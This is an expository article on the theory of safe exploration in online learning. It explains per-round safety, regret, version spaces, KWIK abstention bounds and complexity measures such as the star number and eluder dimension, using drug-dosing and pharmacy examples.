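# Safe exploration in online learning: what it costs never to take an unsafe action

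## Learning while every action must be safe

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trying actions when some of them do unacceptable harm and the learner does not know beforehand which ones. Its mathematical version is part of online learning, the branch of machine learning theory in which a learner acts in a sequence of rounds and sees some of the consequences after each. The learner's score counts every round, including the early ones in which it knows almost nothing. Safe exploration adds the condition that the learner must avoid unsafe actions in every round, even while it is still learning which actions are unsafe.

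Clinical dosing is a clear example. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (2021) describes a trial in which a series of patients receive a new drug that is more effective but also more harmful at higher doses. The scientist may know a safe low dose, but the drug may only start to work at higher doses, so the trial has to find out how high the dose can safely go. Because every dose is given to a real patient, the trial must find that limit without exceeding it.

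### One round, and what counts as doing well

Sridharan and Yoo (2025), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, give the problem a general form. Each round runs as follows.

1. A context xₜ arrives, which is whatever the learner can observe before acting, such as a patient's age and laboratory results.
2. The learner chooses an action aₜ, here a dose.
3. An outcome yₜ follows, and with it a loss ℓ(aₜ, xₜ, yₜ) between 0 and 1, for instance how much of the illness remains.
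4. The learner receives safety feedback zₜ, typically a noisy reading of how close the action came to the limit.

Sridharan and Yoo assume that the learner sees yₜ in full, so it can calculate the loss any other action would have brought. A doctor can't do this, because a patient's response to 10 mg does not reveal the response to 30 mg. The assumption is still useful because it leaves safety as the only thing the learner has to discover by acting.

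Action a is safe in context x when f⋆(a, x) ≤ 0. The learner doesn't know the function f⋆, but does know a set of candidate rules that contains it. This set represents the learner's prior knowledge and is called the concept class, or the function class when the rules take real values, as they do here. In the dosing model from *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026), toxicity is a known increasing function of the dose multiplied by a weighted sum of the patient's features, with noise that grows with the dose. The learner doesn't know the weights, so the class contains one rule for each possible set of weights.

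The number of rounds is the horizon, T. Performance over those rounds is the regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best choice that is safe in every round:

Regret(T) = Σₜ ℓ(aₜ, xₜ, yₜ) − min over π of Σₜ ℓ(π(xₜ), xₜ, yₜ)

Here π ranges over a known set of policies (a policy assigns an action to each context), restricted to those with f⋆(π(xₜ), xₜ) ≤ 0 in all T rounds. Because of this restriction, the learner is not penalized for passing up unsafe actions, for example a dose that would have cured the illness but destroyed the liver. The usual goal is regret that grows more slowly than T, so that the average shortfall per round goes to zero. Regret of √T, for instance, is 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round.

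The safety condition, called per-round safety, requires that with probability at least 1−δ the learner takes no unsafe action in any round, whichever rule in the class is true. The δ allows for the chance that noise misleads the learner, and it covers the whole run. With δ = 0.05 and a thousand patients, the chance that any patient gets an unsafe dose is at most 5 per cent, which is a much stronger guarantee than safe doses for 95 per cent of patients.

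The learner has no feedback in the first round, so Sridharan and Yoo assume an initial safe set, a non-empty set of actions that the learner is told are safe before it starts. They note that learning is impossible without one. Sometimes the model's assumptions provide this set. In Dragazis and Pacchiano's model, the zero dose is always safe, but the learner learns nothing about the drug from giving it. Known bounds on the weights, the patients' features and the noise also limit how toxic the drug could be for anyone. Dragazis and Pacchiano use these bounds to derive a range of small positive doses that are safe from the start.

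### Weaker requirements that also go by the name of safety

Much of the literature on safe learning limits harm on average. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) shows what this permits, using an example with two treatments. One has mean reward 1/2 and no risk, and the other has mean reward 1 and mean risk 1. If the trial only has to keep its average risk below α, the optimal plan gives the risky treatment to a share α of the patients and the harmless one to the rest. With α = 0.1 and a thousand patients, a hundred people get the harmful treatment. Learning more about the treatments would not prevent this, because the harm is part of the optimal plan, and a learner with low regret against that plan has to do much the same. Chen and colleagues write that nothing is gained by alternating ineffective placebos with effective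 but harmful doses.

In reinforcement learning, where actions also change the situation the learner faces next, the standard version of the averaged limit is a cap on expected cumulative cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the field's most popular formulations. It is appealing partly because costs add up over time just as rewards do, so one can subtract a weighted cost from the reward and train on the result.

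A safety constraint can be turned into a penalty for failure, and a large enough penalty is often sufficient to make the final controller safe. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) show that some finite penalty always makes the optimal controller safe and that raising it further does not harm optimality, although the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute. Their result applies to the optimal controller, but a learner still searching for that controller finds out which actions are penalized by taking them. For example, raising the penalty for a toxic dose from ten to ten thousand does not reveal which dose is toxic. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) makes the same distinction between general safe reinforcement learning, which needs a safe final policy, and safe exploration, which needs every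 intermediate policy to be safe too.

If f⋆ describes expected toxicity, a dose can satisfy f⋆ ≤ 0 and still poison a patient who reacts unusually badly. Dragazis and Pacchiano object to expected-cost constraints for this reason, since higher doses tend to have more variable effects. They instead require that the actual toxicity stay below the limit with probability at least 1−δ in each round. The δ applies to each patient separately, so at δ = 0.01, ten out of a thousand patients could exceed the limit. A guarantee about realised harm can therefore be stricter than one about expected harm, because it covers each patient's actual outcome, even though it may be allowed to fail more often.

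### What the learner can certify

To see how a learner can keep every round safe and still learn, suppose that toxicity rises in proportion to the dose, that the toxicity limit is 10, and that the doctor considers only three rates possible. The table gives the toxicity of four doses at each rate.

| Dose | Rule A (0.3 per mg) | Rule B (0.4 per mg) | Rule C (0.6 per mg) | Status at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
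| 10 mg | 3, safe | 4, safe | 6, safe | certified |
| 20 mg | 6, safe | 8, safe | 12, unsafe | possibly safe, not certified |
| 30 mg | 9, safe | 12, unsafe | 18, unsafe | possibly safe, not certified |
| 40 mg | 12, unsafe | 16, unsafe | 24, unsafe | unsafe under every rule |

The version space is the set of rules still consistent with everything the learner has observed. At the start it contains all three rules. The certified set contains the actions that are safe under every rule in the version space, which at the start is only 10 mg. The possibly safe set contains the actions that are safe under at least one of those rules, which at the start are 10, 20 and 30 mg. Papers usually call these the pessimistic set and the optimistic set.

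Suppose rule B is true and toxicity readings are off by at most 1. The first patient gets 10 mg, the only certified dose, and the reading is 3.6. That is compatible with A and B but too far from the 6 that C predicts, so C is ruled out and 20 mg joins the certified set. The predictions of the two remaining rules differ more at 20 mg, where A predicts 6 and B predicts 8. The second patient gets that dose, and the reading is 7.4, which rules out A. The certified set and the possibly safe set now both consist of 10 and 20 mg, so the doctor has ruled out 30 mg without giving it to anyone.

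Real noise seldom has a hard bound. Sridharan and Yoo therefore run a regression method alongside the learner and keep every rule whose total squared difference from the method's predictions stays below a threshold. They set the threshold so that f⋆ is kept with high probability. As long as it is, every action in the certified set is safe, because a certified action must be safe under all the kept rules, including f⋆. Every safe action is also in the possibly safe set, because an action needs to be safe under only one kept rule to be included. With contexts, the learner recomputes both sets in each round, and a dose that it can certify for one patient may be uncertified for the next, whose kidneys are weaker.

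These two inclusions show why staying safe can make a learner do worse. A learner that does as well as the best possibly safe action also does as well as the best safe one, but to be safe in every round it must choose from the certified set. While the sets differ, it may have to take a worse action than it would with full knowledge, as the first patient had to take 10 mg when 20 mg would have been safe and better.

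How fast the gap closes depends heavily on the feedback. If the doctor learns only whether a dose was safe, with no toxicity reading, then a trial at 10 mg eliminates none of the three rules, because all three classify that dose as safe. The certified set stays at 10 mg for every later patient. In general, a certified action is by definition one that every remaining rule classifies as safe, so a noiseless yes-or-no label on it can never shrink the version space. The learner then needs graded readings or information from a source other than its own actions to make progress.

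### Why ordinary exploration fails

Standard methods avoid this difficulty by trying everything. Their simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which the learner has a fixed set of actions, called arms, and sees a reward only for the arm it picks. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) shows why such a learner has to experiment. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1/2, and another gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. A greedy learner tries each arm once and from then on picks whichever has the better average so far. With probability 1/4, the better arm gives 0 on its single trial and the learner never goes back to it, so the learner's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

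The classical remedies force the learner to keep exploring. The ε-greedy method plays a uniformly random arm in a fraction ε of the rounds. The upper confidence bound method, UCB, plays the arm whose reward could still plausibly be the highest, which favours arms that have been tried only a few times. With A arms, UCB's regret over T rounds grows roughly as √(AT), close to the best that any method can guarantee. Foster and Rakhlin explain the dependence on A by saying that "we must explore all actions to learn", which a learner may not do if every action must be safe.

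The guarantees hold despite all this experimenting because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so one bad pull loses at most 1 and later rounds can make up for it. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that this assumes all errors are recoverable. They construct a problem with unbounded losses in which any algorithm that always acts in the first round, instead of abstaining, has infinite expected regret. Even when losses are bounded, low regret does not guarantee safety. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that sublinear regret allows any number of mistakes as long as their average goes to zero. A regret of 100 over 10,000 patients is excellent by the usual standard, but it could include 100 complete disasters.

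Careful exploration alone cannot guarantee safety, as the "Heaven or Hell" problem shows. One of two actions has unboundedly good reward and the other unboundedly bad, and the learner has no way to tell them apart beforehand. Its first choice therefore can't depend on which action is bad, so in one of the two possible worlds it picks the bad action with probability at least one half. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a sequential version in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner finds out which is which only after making that irreversible choice.

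The class contains two rules. Each makes one of two actions safe and the other unsafe, and they disagree about which is safe. The certified set is therefore empty, and no learner can achieve per-round safety for any δ below 1/2. Adding a third action that is safe under both rules makes the safety guarantee achievable. But if playing the third action reveals nothing about the other two, the learner must play it forever, and the learner's regret grows in proportion to T whenever the safe one of the original two is better.

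Some further assumption is therefore unavoidable. The extreme choice is to give the learner the exact safety rule in advance, which removes the problem altogether. Short of that, four assumptions are in use, often in combination:

- The learner knows at least one safe action from the start, in many models with a known safety margin, the distance between that action's constraint value and the limit.
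- The rules in the class link actions to one another, so that evidence from a certified action bears on actions the learner has not tried.
- The learner can ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in an unfamiliar situation.
- The guarantee tolerates some violations, as in the method of Chen and colleagues, which plays unsafe arms a number of times that grows only with the logarithm of T.

The dosing table relied on the first two. The doctor knew that 10 mg was safe, and proportionality made a reading at 10 mg evidence about 20 mg. If the class instead allowed toxicity at each dose to take any value regardless of the others, readings at 10 mg would give no evidence about 20 mg, however many patients had taken 10 mg without harm.

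## Why a learner that may not err pays for the size of its class

In the dosing table, the doctor considered three rules and had to treat two patients cautiously to find the true one. With larger classes, the number of cautious rounds can grow as fast as the number of rules, even where a learner that is allowed to make mistakes would need only a few. The difference is easiest to see in finite classes with noiseless feedback, where one can count both quantities exactly.

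In each round a situation x arrives, and every rule in a finite class H classifies it as safe or unsafe. One of the rules, h⋆, classifies every situation correctly. The learner predicts whether x is safe. An adversary may choose the situations and their order, so any guarantee must hold for every sequence.

### Counting mistakes and counting abstentions

In each round, the halving algorithm predicts the label that most rules in the version space give, receives the correct label, and discards every rule that was wrong. Whenever the algorithm makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong too, so at most |H|/2ᵏ rules remain after k mistakes. The true rule is never discarded, so |H|/2ᵏ ≥ 1, and k is at most log₂|H|.

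*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines the KWIK model, in which a learner may answer "I don't know" but must be right whenever it gives any other answer. As with per-round safety, the chance of a failure anywhere in the run may be at most δ. The learner sees the correct label only after abstaining, and its score is the number of abstentions.

For finite classes, Li and colleagues use a method called enumeration. The learner answers when all rules in the version space agree and otherwise abstains. Its answers are always right, because the true rule is one of those that agree. When it abstains, at least two remaining rules disagree, so the correct label eliminates at least one of them. The version space starts with |H| rules and always keeps the true one, so the learner abstains at most |H|−1 times. The learner doesn't see labels in rounds when it answers, but those labels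 couldn't shrink the version space anyway.

With 1,024 rules, the halving algorithm makes at most 10 mistakes, while enumeration may abstain up to 1,023 times. Doubling the number of rules adds one possible mistake but roughly doubles the possible abstentions.

For some classes, no method can abstain less than enumeration does. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, show that this happens when every group of two or more rules has a situation in which exactly one rule disagrees with all the others. The adversary presents such a situation for the remaining rules, the learner has to abstain, and the adversary reveals the label that all but one of the rules gave. Each abstention eliminates only one rule, so the learner needs |H|−1 abstentions.

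Dose limits meet this condition. Suppose the highest safe dose of a drug is a whole number of milligrams from 1 to 1,000, and prescriptions arrive for 2 mg, 3 mg, 4 mg, and so on up to 1,000 mg. If the true limit is 1,000 mg, every prescription is safe, and each answer rules out only the lowest limit still possible. The learner therefore abstains 999 times. A learner that could choose which doses to check would find the limit in about ten checks by halving the range each time, but a KWIK learner has to take prescriptions in the order they arrive.

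Other classes require far fewer abstentions than the number of situations would suggest. In an example from Li and colleagues, a bar has n regular customers, including an instigator and a peacemaker, and a fight breaks out whenever the instigator is there without the peacemaker. With 20 customers there are more than a million possible groups, and a learner that memorised the outcome for each group might have to abstain on all of them. But there are only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to assign the two roles, so enumeration abstains at most 379 times.

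If a KWIK learner guesses whenever it would have abstained, its bound on abstentions becomes a bound on mistakes. Converting a learner that makes mistakes into a KWIK learner can fail badly, as the next example shows.

### One danger among N situations

Suppose an automated pharmacy handles N drug combinations, at most one of which is dangerous. The class therefore has N+1 rules. Under rule 0, no combination is dangerous, and under rule i, for each i from 1 to N, only combination i is dangerous. The pharmacy can dispense a combination or refer it to a pharmacist, who checks it and reports whether it was safe. Referral is the fallback action, which is known to be safe but is usually worse than the best safe action. Each referral incurs a loss of c in delay and staff time.

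A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can dispense everything. If there is a dangerous combination, the learner harms one patient and learns the true rule from that harm, so it makes at most one mistake, however large N is.

A learner that may not err has to refer every new combination until it finds the dangerous one. When combination i first arrives, rule i is still consistent with all the earlier reports, so dispensing could be unsafe. If all the combinations are harmless, the learner refers all N of them, which is the full |H|−1. Even after 999 of 1,000 combinations have proved harmless, it can't dispense the last one without a check.

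Sayedi and colleagues use nearly the same class to show how much the two kinds of learner can differ. Each situation is a string of n binary digits, and exactly one string has a positive label. A learner that may err needs to make only one mistake, while a KWIK learner may have to abstain 2ⁿ−1 times, which is 1,048,575 times for n = 20. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) compares the KWIK learner's task to a brute-force search for the one positive point.

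If the 1,001 rules for N = 1,000 are equally likely, a given combination is dangerous with probability 1/1,001. The learner must still check even the first combination, because per-round safety has to hold whichever rule is true. Relying on the odds would save few checks anyway. A pharmacy that accepted a 5 per cent chance of ever causing harm could skip the check for 50 combinations, since 50/1,001 is just under 0.05, but it would still have to check the other 950.

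### A lower bound for every safe learner

The same reasoning applies well beyond this example. Suppose there are situations x₁, …, xₘ with two properties:

- All of them are safe under the true rule h⋆.
- For each i, the class contains a rule hᵢ that agrees with h⋆ on x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁ but makes xᵢ unsafe.

The situations arrive in this order, and x₁ then returns in every later round. In each round the learner either acts or falls back. A safe act costs nothing and a fallback costs c. Any learner that satisfies per-round safety then has

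E[Regret(T)] ≥ (1−δ) · c · min(T, m).

The proof compares two possible worlds, one in which h⋆ is true and one in which hᵢ is true.

1. The feedback in a round depends only on what the true rule gives for that round's situation. The rules h⋆ and hᵢ agree on the first i−1 situations, so everything the learner observes before it chooses in round i has the same distribution in both worlds.
2. The learner therefore acts in round i with the same probability in both worlds.
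3. In the world of hᵢ, acting in round i is unsafe. Per-round safety limits the probability of any unsafe action to δ, so the learner acts in round i with probability at most δ.
4. By step 2, this is also true in the world of h⋆, where acting would have been safe. There the learner falls back with probability at least 1−δ and pays c.
5. Adding up the expected costs of the first min(T, m) rounds gives the bound. Later rounds can't reduce the total, because no choice does better than a safe act that costs nothing.

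Neither randomising nor unlimited computing power helps the learner. The proof holds even if the learner knows the order of the situations in advance and gets full feedback after every fallback, because no evidence before round i distinguishes h⋆ from hᵢ.

In the pharmacy example, suppose rule 0 is true and the N combinations arrive one after another. Rule i agrees with rule 0 on every combination before the ith, so m = N. With N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and c = 1, the expected regret is at least 95 after 100 rounds and at least 950 after a million. A learner can satisfy per-round safety and achieve exactly these values by choosing at random, at the start, either to dispense everything, with probability 0.05, or to check every new combination. Allowing a 5 per cent chance of an unsafe action therefore reduces the expected regret by only 5 per cent.

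This argument is elementary, and Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) published a similar one in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*. They prove a lower bound for deterministic learners with a fixed limit on mistakes. When the limit is zero, their model is KWIK, and the adversary in effect presents a sequence of situations in which both labels are still possible. In their example with four threshold rules, the adversary can force three abstentions from a learner that may not err, whereas halving would make at most two mistakes.

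Low regret can require many labels even when the learner may make mistakes. In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) study a learner that sees a noisy label only when it asks an expert. They prove that the number of questions needed for low regret can grow with the star number, a quantity related to m, even if the expert always has a clear preference. The pharmacy example suggests why. The learner that dispensed everything needed only one mistake because it saw the harm. Without that feedback, it could go on dispensing the dangerous combination indefinitely.

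### Why m can be much smaller than the class

The lower bound depends on the sequence length m, which may be small even for a very large class. Li and colleagues describe a traveller in a road network where the cost of each road is a weighted sum of three known features, with unknown weights. Suppose a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. The traveller can subtract to find that a road with features (0, 1, 1) costs 2 without having used it, but still doesn't know the cost of a road with features (0, 0, 1). Infinitely many sets of weights are possible, but if the observed costs are noiseless, the traveller has to abstain at most three times, because three independent observations determine all the weights. With d features, the limit is d abstentions.

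Yes-or-no rules can also let a learner use what it sees in one situation to predict others, but how much this helps depends on which label means danger. A conjunction is a rule that requires some of n switches to be in particular positions. Li and colleagues use conjunctions to distinguish learners that may err from KWIK learners, which may not. A learner that may err can guess "false" when uncertain and make at most n+1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may have to abstain a number of times that grows exponentially with n.

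Suppose first that an action is safe exactly when the conjunction holds, so guessing "false" means falling back. The learner starts by treating every possible requirement as real, including contradictory ones, so at first it always falls back. If the feedback shows that a situation was safe, the learner drops every requirement the situation did not meet. The first such fallback leaves n requirements, and each later one removes at least one more, so the learner makes at most n+1 needless fallbacks. It never acts unsafely, because it never drops a real requirement. The KWIK count is much higher because, unlike regret, it includes abstentions in dangerous situations, where a fully informed learner would also have fallen back.

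If the conjunction instead describes when an action is dangerous, guessing "false" means acting, and a wrong guess causes an accident. Such a conjunction can make the action dangerous in only one of the 2ⁿ combinations of positions of n switches, as in the pharmacy problem. For 20 switches, the learner may have to fall back needlessly 1,048,575 times, compared with at most 21 when the conjunction describes safety.

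The sequence in the lower bound captures this difference because every situation in it must be safe under the true rule. Without that requirement, the length of the longest possible sequence is called the eluder dimension.

### What a large number of rounds changes

Avoiding unsafe actions accounts for most of the loss unless the number of rounds is large. The table gives values for N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and c = 1, with √T in the last column for comparison.

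| Rounds T | Expected regret from safety, at least | Per round | √T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 0.95 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 950 | 0.095 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 950 | 0.00095 | 1,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 950 | 0.0000095 | 10,000 |

During the first thousand rounds, the learner does almost as badly as one that always falls back. After that, it has checked every combination and loses nothing more. Its total loss from the earlier referrals stays at 950, so its average loss per round goes to zero, which counts as success by the usual standard for regret. But a pharmacy that closes after 500 prescriptions would have gained almost nothing from the learning.

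In most problems, a learner that knows exactly which actions are safe still has to find out which of them is best, and when losses are noisy or unpredictable its regret typically grows like √T. The regret bound of Sridharan and Yoo adds this term to the regret from learning the constraint. With c = 1, the √T term overtakes a fixed regret of about m once T exceeds about m². For m = 1,000 that takes a million rounds, or 27 years at 100 prescriptions a day. For the 20 switches it takes about 10¹² rounds, or some 35,000 years at one per second. Constants change these figures, but in a rich class the regret from learning the constraint can remain the larger term for longer than any system will run.

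The argument also holds when no adversary chooses the order. If each prescription is for one of the 1,000 combinations at random, about 632 different combinations will appear in the first 1,000 rounds. The learner has to refer each of them on its first appearance with probability at least 0.95, so the expected regret is at least about 600 instead of 950. The rest of the regret comes later, as the remaining combinations appear.

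Noisy checks can make the fixed cost much larger. If a combination harms only some patients, one report isn't enough to tell how dangerous it is. Li and colleagues show that (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) observations are enough to estimate an unknown frequency to within ε with probability 1−δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 185 observations. For 1,000 unrelated combinations, with the 5 per cent error probability divided equally among them, the formula gives 530 observations each, or 530,000 in total. √T would exceed that total only after about 280 billion rounds.

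### When falling back reveals nothing

So far each fallback has revealed whether the action would have been safe. Medical testing can work this way. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2025) model a hospital that either predicts from symptoms whether a patient is sick or pays for a test that reveals the answer. The test is a costly fallback, but its result also helps the hospital predict later cases.

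Other fallbacks give the learner no feedback. In *Online Learning with Abstentions*, Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017) assume that a learner that abstains never sees the true label. One of their examples is a self-driving car that returns control to the driver, and so doesn't find out whether it could have handled the road itself.

For a learner that must never act unsafely, this changes the result completely. Suppose the pharmacist takes over each referred prescription but never reports back. In the world where everything is harmless, consider the first time the learner dispenses combination i. Until then, it has seen nothing that distinguishes rule 0 from rule i, because the two rules agree on all the other combinations and referring combination i gives no information. If rule i were true, the learner could dispense combination i at any point in the run with probability at most δ. The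 same limit therefore applies when rule 0 is true. At every visit to every combination, the learner falls back with probability at least 1−δ, so

E[Regret(T)] ≥ (1−δ) · c · T.

After a million rounds this is 950,000 referrals, compared with 950 when the pharmacist reports back. The average number of referrals per round never falls. The size of the class no longer matters, because two rules that disagree about a single combination are enough to keep the average from falling. With reports, the learner would need at most one referral in that case.

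This can happen even when the class is simple. Sridharan and Yoo describe a constraint whose value is a weighted sum of the action's coordinates, with unknown weights. The only action the learner knows to be safe has every coordinate equal to zero, so, like a zero dose, it gives no information about the weights. A few readings at other points would determine the weights, as in the road network, but the learner can never safely take them. It has to keep playing zero, and its regret can grow in proportion to T.

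A learner that may err can have much lower regret, because acting gives it information that abstaining does not. Cortes and colleagues prove that expected regret over T rounds is at most √(2(c²+1)T ln K) against the best of K experts, each of which either predicts or abstains, where c is the loss from abstaining. Suppose that a mistake has a loss of 1 and a referral a loss of 0.5, and that each of the pharmacy's 1,001 rules serves as an expert that dispenses whatever the rule makes safe and abstains otherwise. After a million rounds, the bound is about 4,200. If everything is harmless, a learner that may not err would have expected regret of at least 475,000.

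Occasional reports are enough to avoid linear regret. If the pharmacist reports back on a random tenth of referrals, the learner must refer a combination ten times on average before it finds out whether the combination is safe. Over the whole run it makes roughly 10 × N referrals, for a total penalty of about 10 × N × c. With N = 1,000 and c = 1, that is about 10,000 referrals and a penalty of about 10,000. Someone still has to provide the reports, and Liaw and Plaut note that as more AI systems are deployed, it may be impractical for each one to have a human supervisor.

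## Which measure of the class determines the cost

The number of rules in a class is a poor guide to how many times a learner must abstain to stay safe. The pharmacy's 1,001 rules can force 1,000 referrals, while the traveller in the road network faced infinitely many sets of weights and needed only three abstentions. Learning theory has other measures of how rich a class is. Four of them matter here, and two small classes are enough to distinguish them.

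### Four measures and two classes

The two classes each contain 1,001 rules that label 1,000 situations as safe or unsafe. In the pharmacy's class of single exceptions, each rule labels at most one situation unsafe. In the class of thresholds, the situations are doses from 1 to 1,000 mg, and each rule sets a limit from 0 to 1,000 mg above which every dose is unsafe.

The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of points that its rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for both classes, because neither can label a pair of points in all four ways. No rule in one class labels two drug combinations unsafe, and no rule in the other labels 20 mg unsafe but 30 mg safe.

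The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner. For single exceptions it is 1, because a learner that dispenses everything errs at most once. For thresholds, the adversary asks about a dose in the middle of the range, declares the learner's answer wrong, and repeats this with the limits that are still possible. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) gives the exact value for c thresholds as log₂ c rounded down, which is 9 for 1,001 thresholds.

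The star number is the size of the largest set of points where, for each point, some rule disagrees with a reference rule on that point but agrees with it on all the others in the set. If the reference rule is "everything is harmless", all 1,000 drug combinations form such a set. For thresholds the star number is only 2. If the reference limit is 300 mg, the doses 300 and 301 mg form such a set, because lowering the limit by 1 mg changes only the label of 300 mg, and raising it by 1 mg changes only the label of 301 mg. The set would no longer qualify if it included 200 mg, because any rule that makes 200 mg unsafe also makes 300 mg unsafe.

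The eluder dimension has a weaker requirement because it puts the points in a sequence. Each point still needs a rule that differs from the reference there, but that rule has to agree with the reference only on the earlier points. For thresholds, the reference limit can be 1,000 mg, with the doses in ascending order. A limit of 299 mg agrees with the reference on the first 299 doses and differs at 300 mg. Every other dose has a limit that works the same way, so the sequence has length 1,000.

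| Measure | Single exceptions | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | 1 | 1 |
| Littlestone dimension | 1 | 9 |
| Star number | 1,000 | 2 |
| Eluder dimension | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If each fallback reveals the correct label, as in the pharmacy, then a learner that acts only when all remaining rules agree has a worst-case number of fallbacks exactly equal to the eluder dimension. This learner falls back only when the earlier labels don't determine the new one. The situations on which it falls back therefore form an eluder sequence, so there can be no more of them than the eluder dimension. An adversary can force that many fallbacks on any learner that must never err by presenting a longest eluder sequence.

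Regret is smaller when some of those fallbacks were right. Suppose the true limit is 300 mg, and the doses arrive from 1 up to 300 mg and then from 1,000 down to 301 mg. The learner still falls back 1,000 times, but a fully informed learner would also have fallen back on the last 700, so only the first 300 count towards the min(T, m) bound.

### How much the order matters

With thresholds, the order in which doses arrive causes almost all of the fallbacks. In the dose-limit example, a learner that can ask about any dose without giving it needs only about 10 questions, while prescriptions in ascending order can force it to fall back 1,000 times. If the limit is 1,000 mg and the prescriptions arrive in descending order, one fallback is enough, because once the learner knows that 1,000 mg is safe, it knows that every lower dose is safe too.

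A random order is nearly as good as free choice. If all 1,000 doses are safe and each arrives once, in random order, the learner falls back only when a dose is higher than every dose before it. This happens on the i-th arrival with probability 1/i, so the learner falls back about 7.5 times on average. In the pharmacy, the learner refers all 1,000 combinations regardless of their order.

The star number captures this difference. *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension* (Hanneke, 2024) cites a bound for a learner that requests a label only where the remaining rules disagree. If T situations are independent random draws, the learner needs roughly s·log T labels, where s is the star number. A learner that falls back in those rounds and acts in all the others therefore never errs and falls back about s·log T times. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and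 colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that may sometimes err. An adversary inserts situations among random ones, and the learner can abstain on the inserted ones without penalty. If the learner knows the distribution of the random situations, its mistakes plus its abstentions on random situations total on the order of d² log T, where d is the VC dimension. That total would be small for the pharmacy, but it includes mistakes, which per-round safety rules out.

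These measures can differ widely in a practical problem, such as finding an interval of unsafe speeds. Suppose a machine shakes itself apart at speeds within some unknown band, or at no speed, and the operator can choose among 1,000 speeds. This gives 500,501 possible rules. By the formula of Daga and Ramu, whose proof passed the proof checker Lean, a learner that may err can learn the rule with at most 18 mistakes. But the band could be a single speed wide, so the class contains all the single exceptions, and both the star number and the eluder dimension are 1,000. A learner that may not err has to check every speed, in whatever order, to be sure there is no dangerous band.

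### Two patterns behind every long sequence

Any class with a large eluder dimension contains a copy of one of the two examples. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) proves this using Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any large enough structure.

For any two points in an eluder sequence, the earlier point's rule either agrees or disagrees with the reference rule at the later point. We colour the pair red if the rules agree there and blue if they disagree. By Ramsey's theorem, any 4ᵏ points include k whose pairs all have the same colour. If the pairs are all red, each rule differs from the reference only at its own point among the k, as with single exceptions. If they are all blue, each rule differs from the reference at its own point and at every later point among the k, as with thresholds.

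The copy may be much smaller than the sequence. A sequence of 1,024 points is only guaranteed to contain five points that form one of the patterns. Li, Foster and colleagues also use random labels to show that some classes have eluder dimension N even though neither pattern in them is longer than a constant multiple of log N. A class can therefore have a large eluder dimension without resembling either example on a large scale.

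### What version spaces add

Hanneke explains the star number and the eluder dimension through version spaces. The star number is the VC dimension of the collection of all version spaces, with rules treated as points. Each point in a star set has its own rule, and observing that point's label eliminates its rule and none of the other points' rules. A learner can therefore eliminate any subset of these rules and keep the rest by choosing which points to observe, so the version spaces label the rules in every possible way.

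The eluder dimension is the largest number of steps in a chain of version spaces in which each is strictly smaller than the one before. Hanneke calls this the threshold dimension of the version spaces. Each time a cautious learner falls back, it moves one step down such a chain. With thresholds in ascending order, each step removes a single rule, whereas each step of a binary search removes half of those remaining.

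Hanneke also proves that no infinite class of yes-or-no rules has both a finite Littlestone dimension L and a finite star number s. The proof uses a learner that can query the label of any point.

1. Run the learner that makes the fewest mistakes in the worst case. At any moment it has a prediction for every point, and together these predictions form a labelling f.
2. By an earlier result of Hanneke and Yang, some set of at most s points pins f down, in the sense that at most one rule in the class agrees with f on all of them. Ask about those points.
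3. If every answer matches f, at most one rule is left and the search is over. Otherwise an answer contradicts a prediction, so the learner has made a mistake, and it can make at most L of those.
4. The search therefore ends after at most s·L questions. Since q yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^q rules, the class has at most 2^(s·L) rules.

An infinite class must therefore have an infinite star number or an infinite Littlestone dimension. Thresholds on a continuous range of doses have star number 2, but their Littlestone dimension is infinite because an adversary can keep halving the range forever. The class in the pharmacy example, where the supply of new drug combinations is unlimited, has Littlestone dimension 1 and an infinite star number.

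Any infinite class that a learner can learn with a finite number of mistakes therefore has an infinite star number. For every n, there are n points such that, for each point, some rule in the class disagrees with the reference rule at that point and at none of the others. A learner that may never err can therefore have to fall back n times, even if the order of the points is random or helpful. As with conjunctions, whether these fallbacks add to regret depends on whether the exceptions are the dangerous cases or the safe ones.

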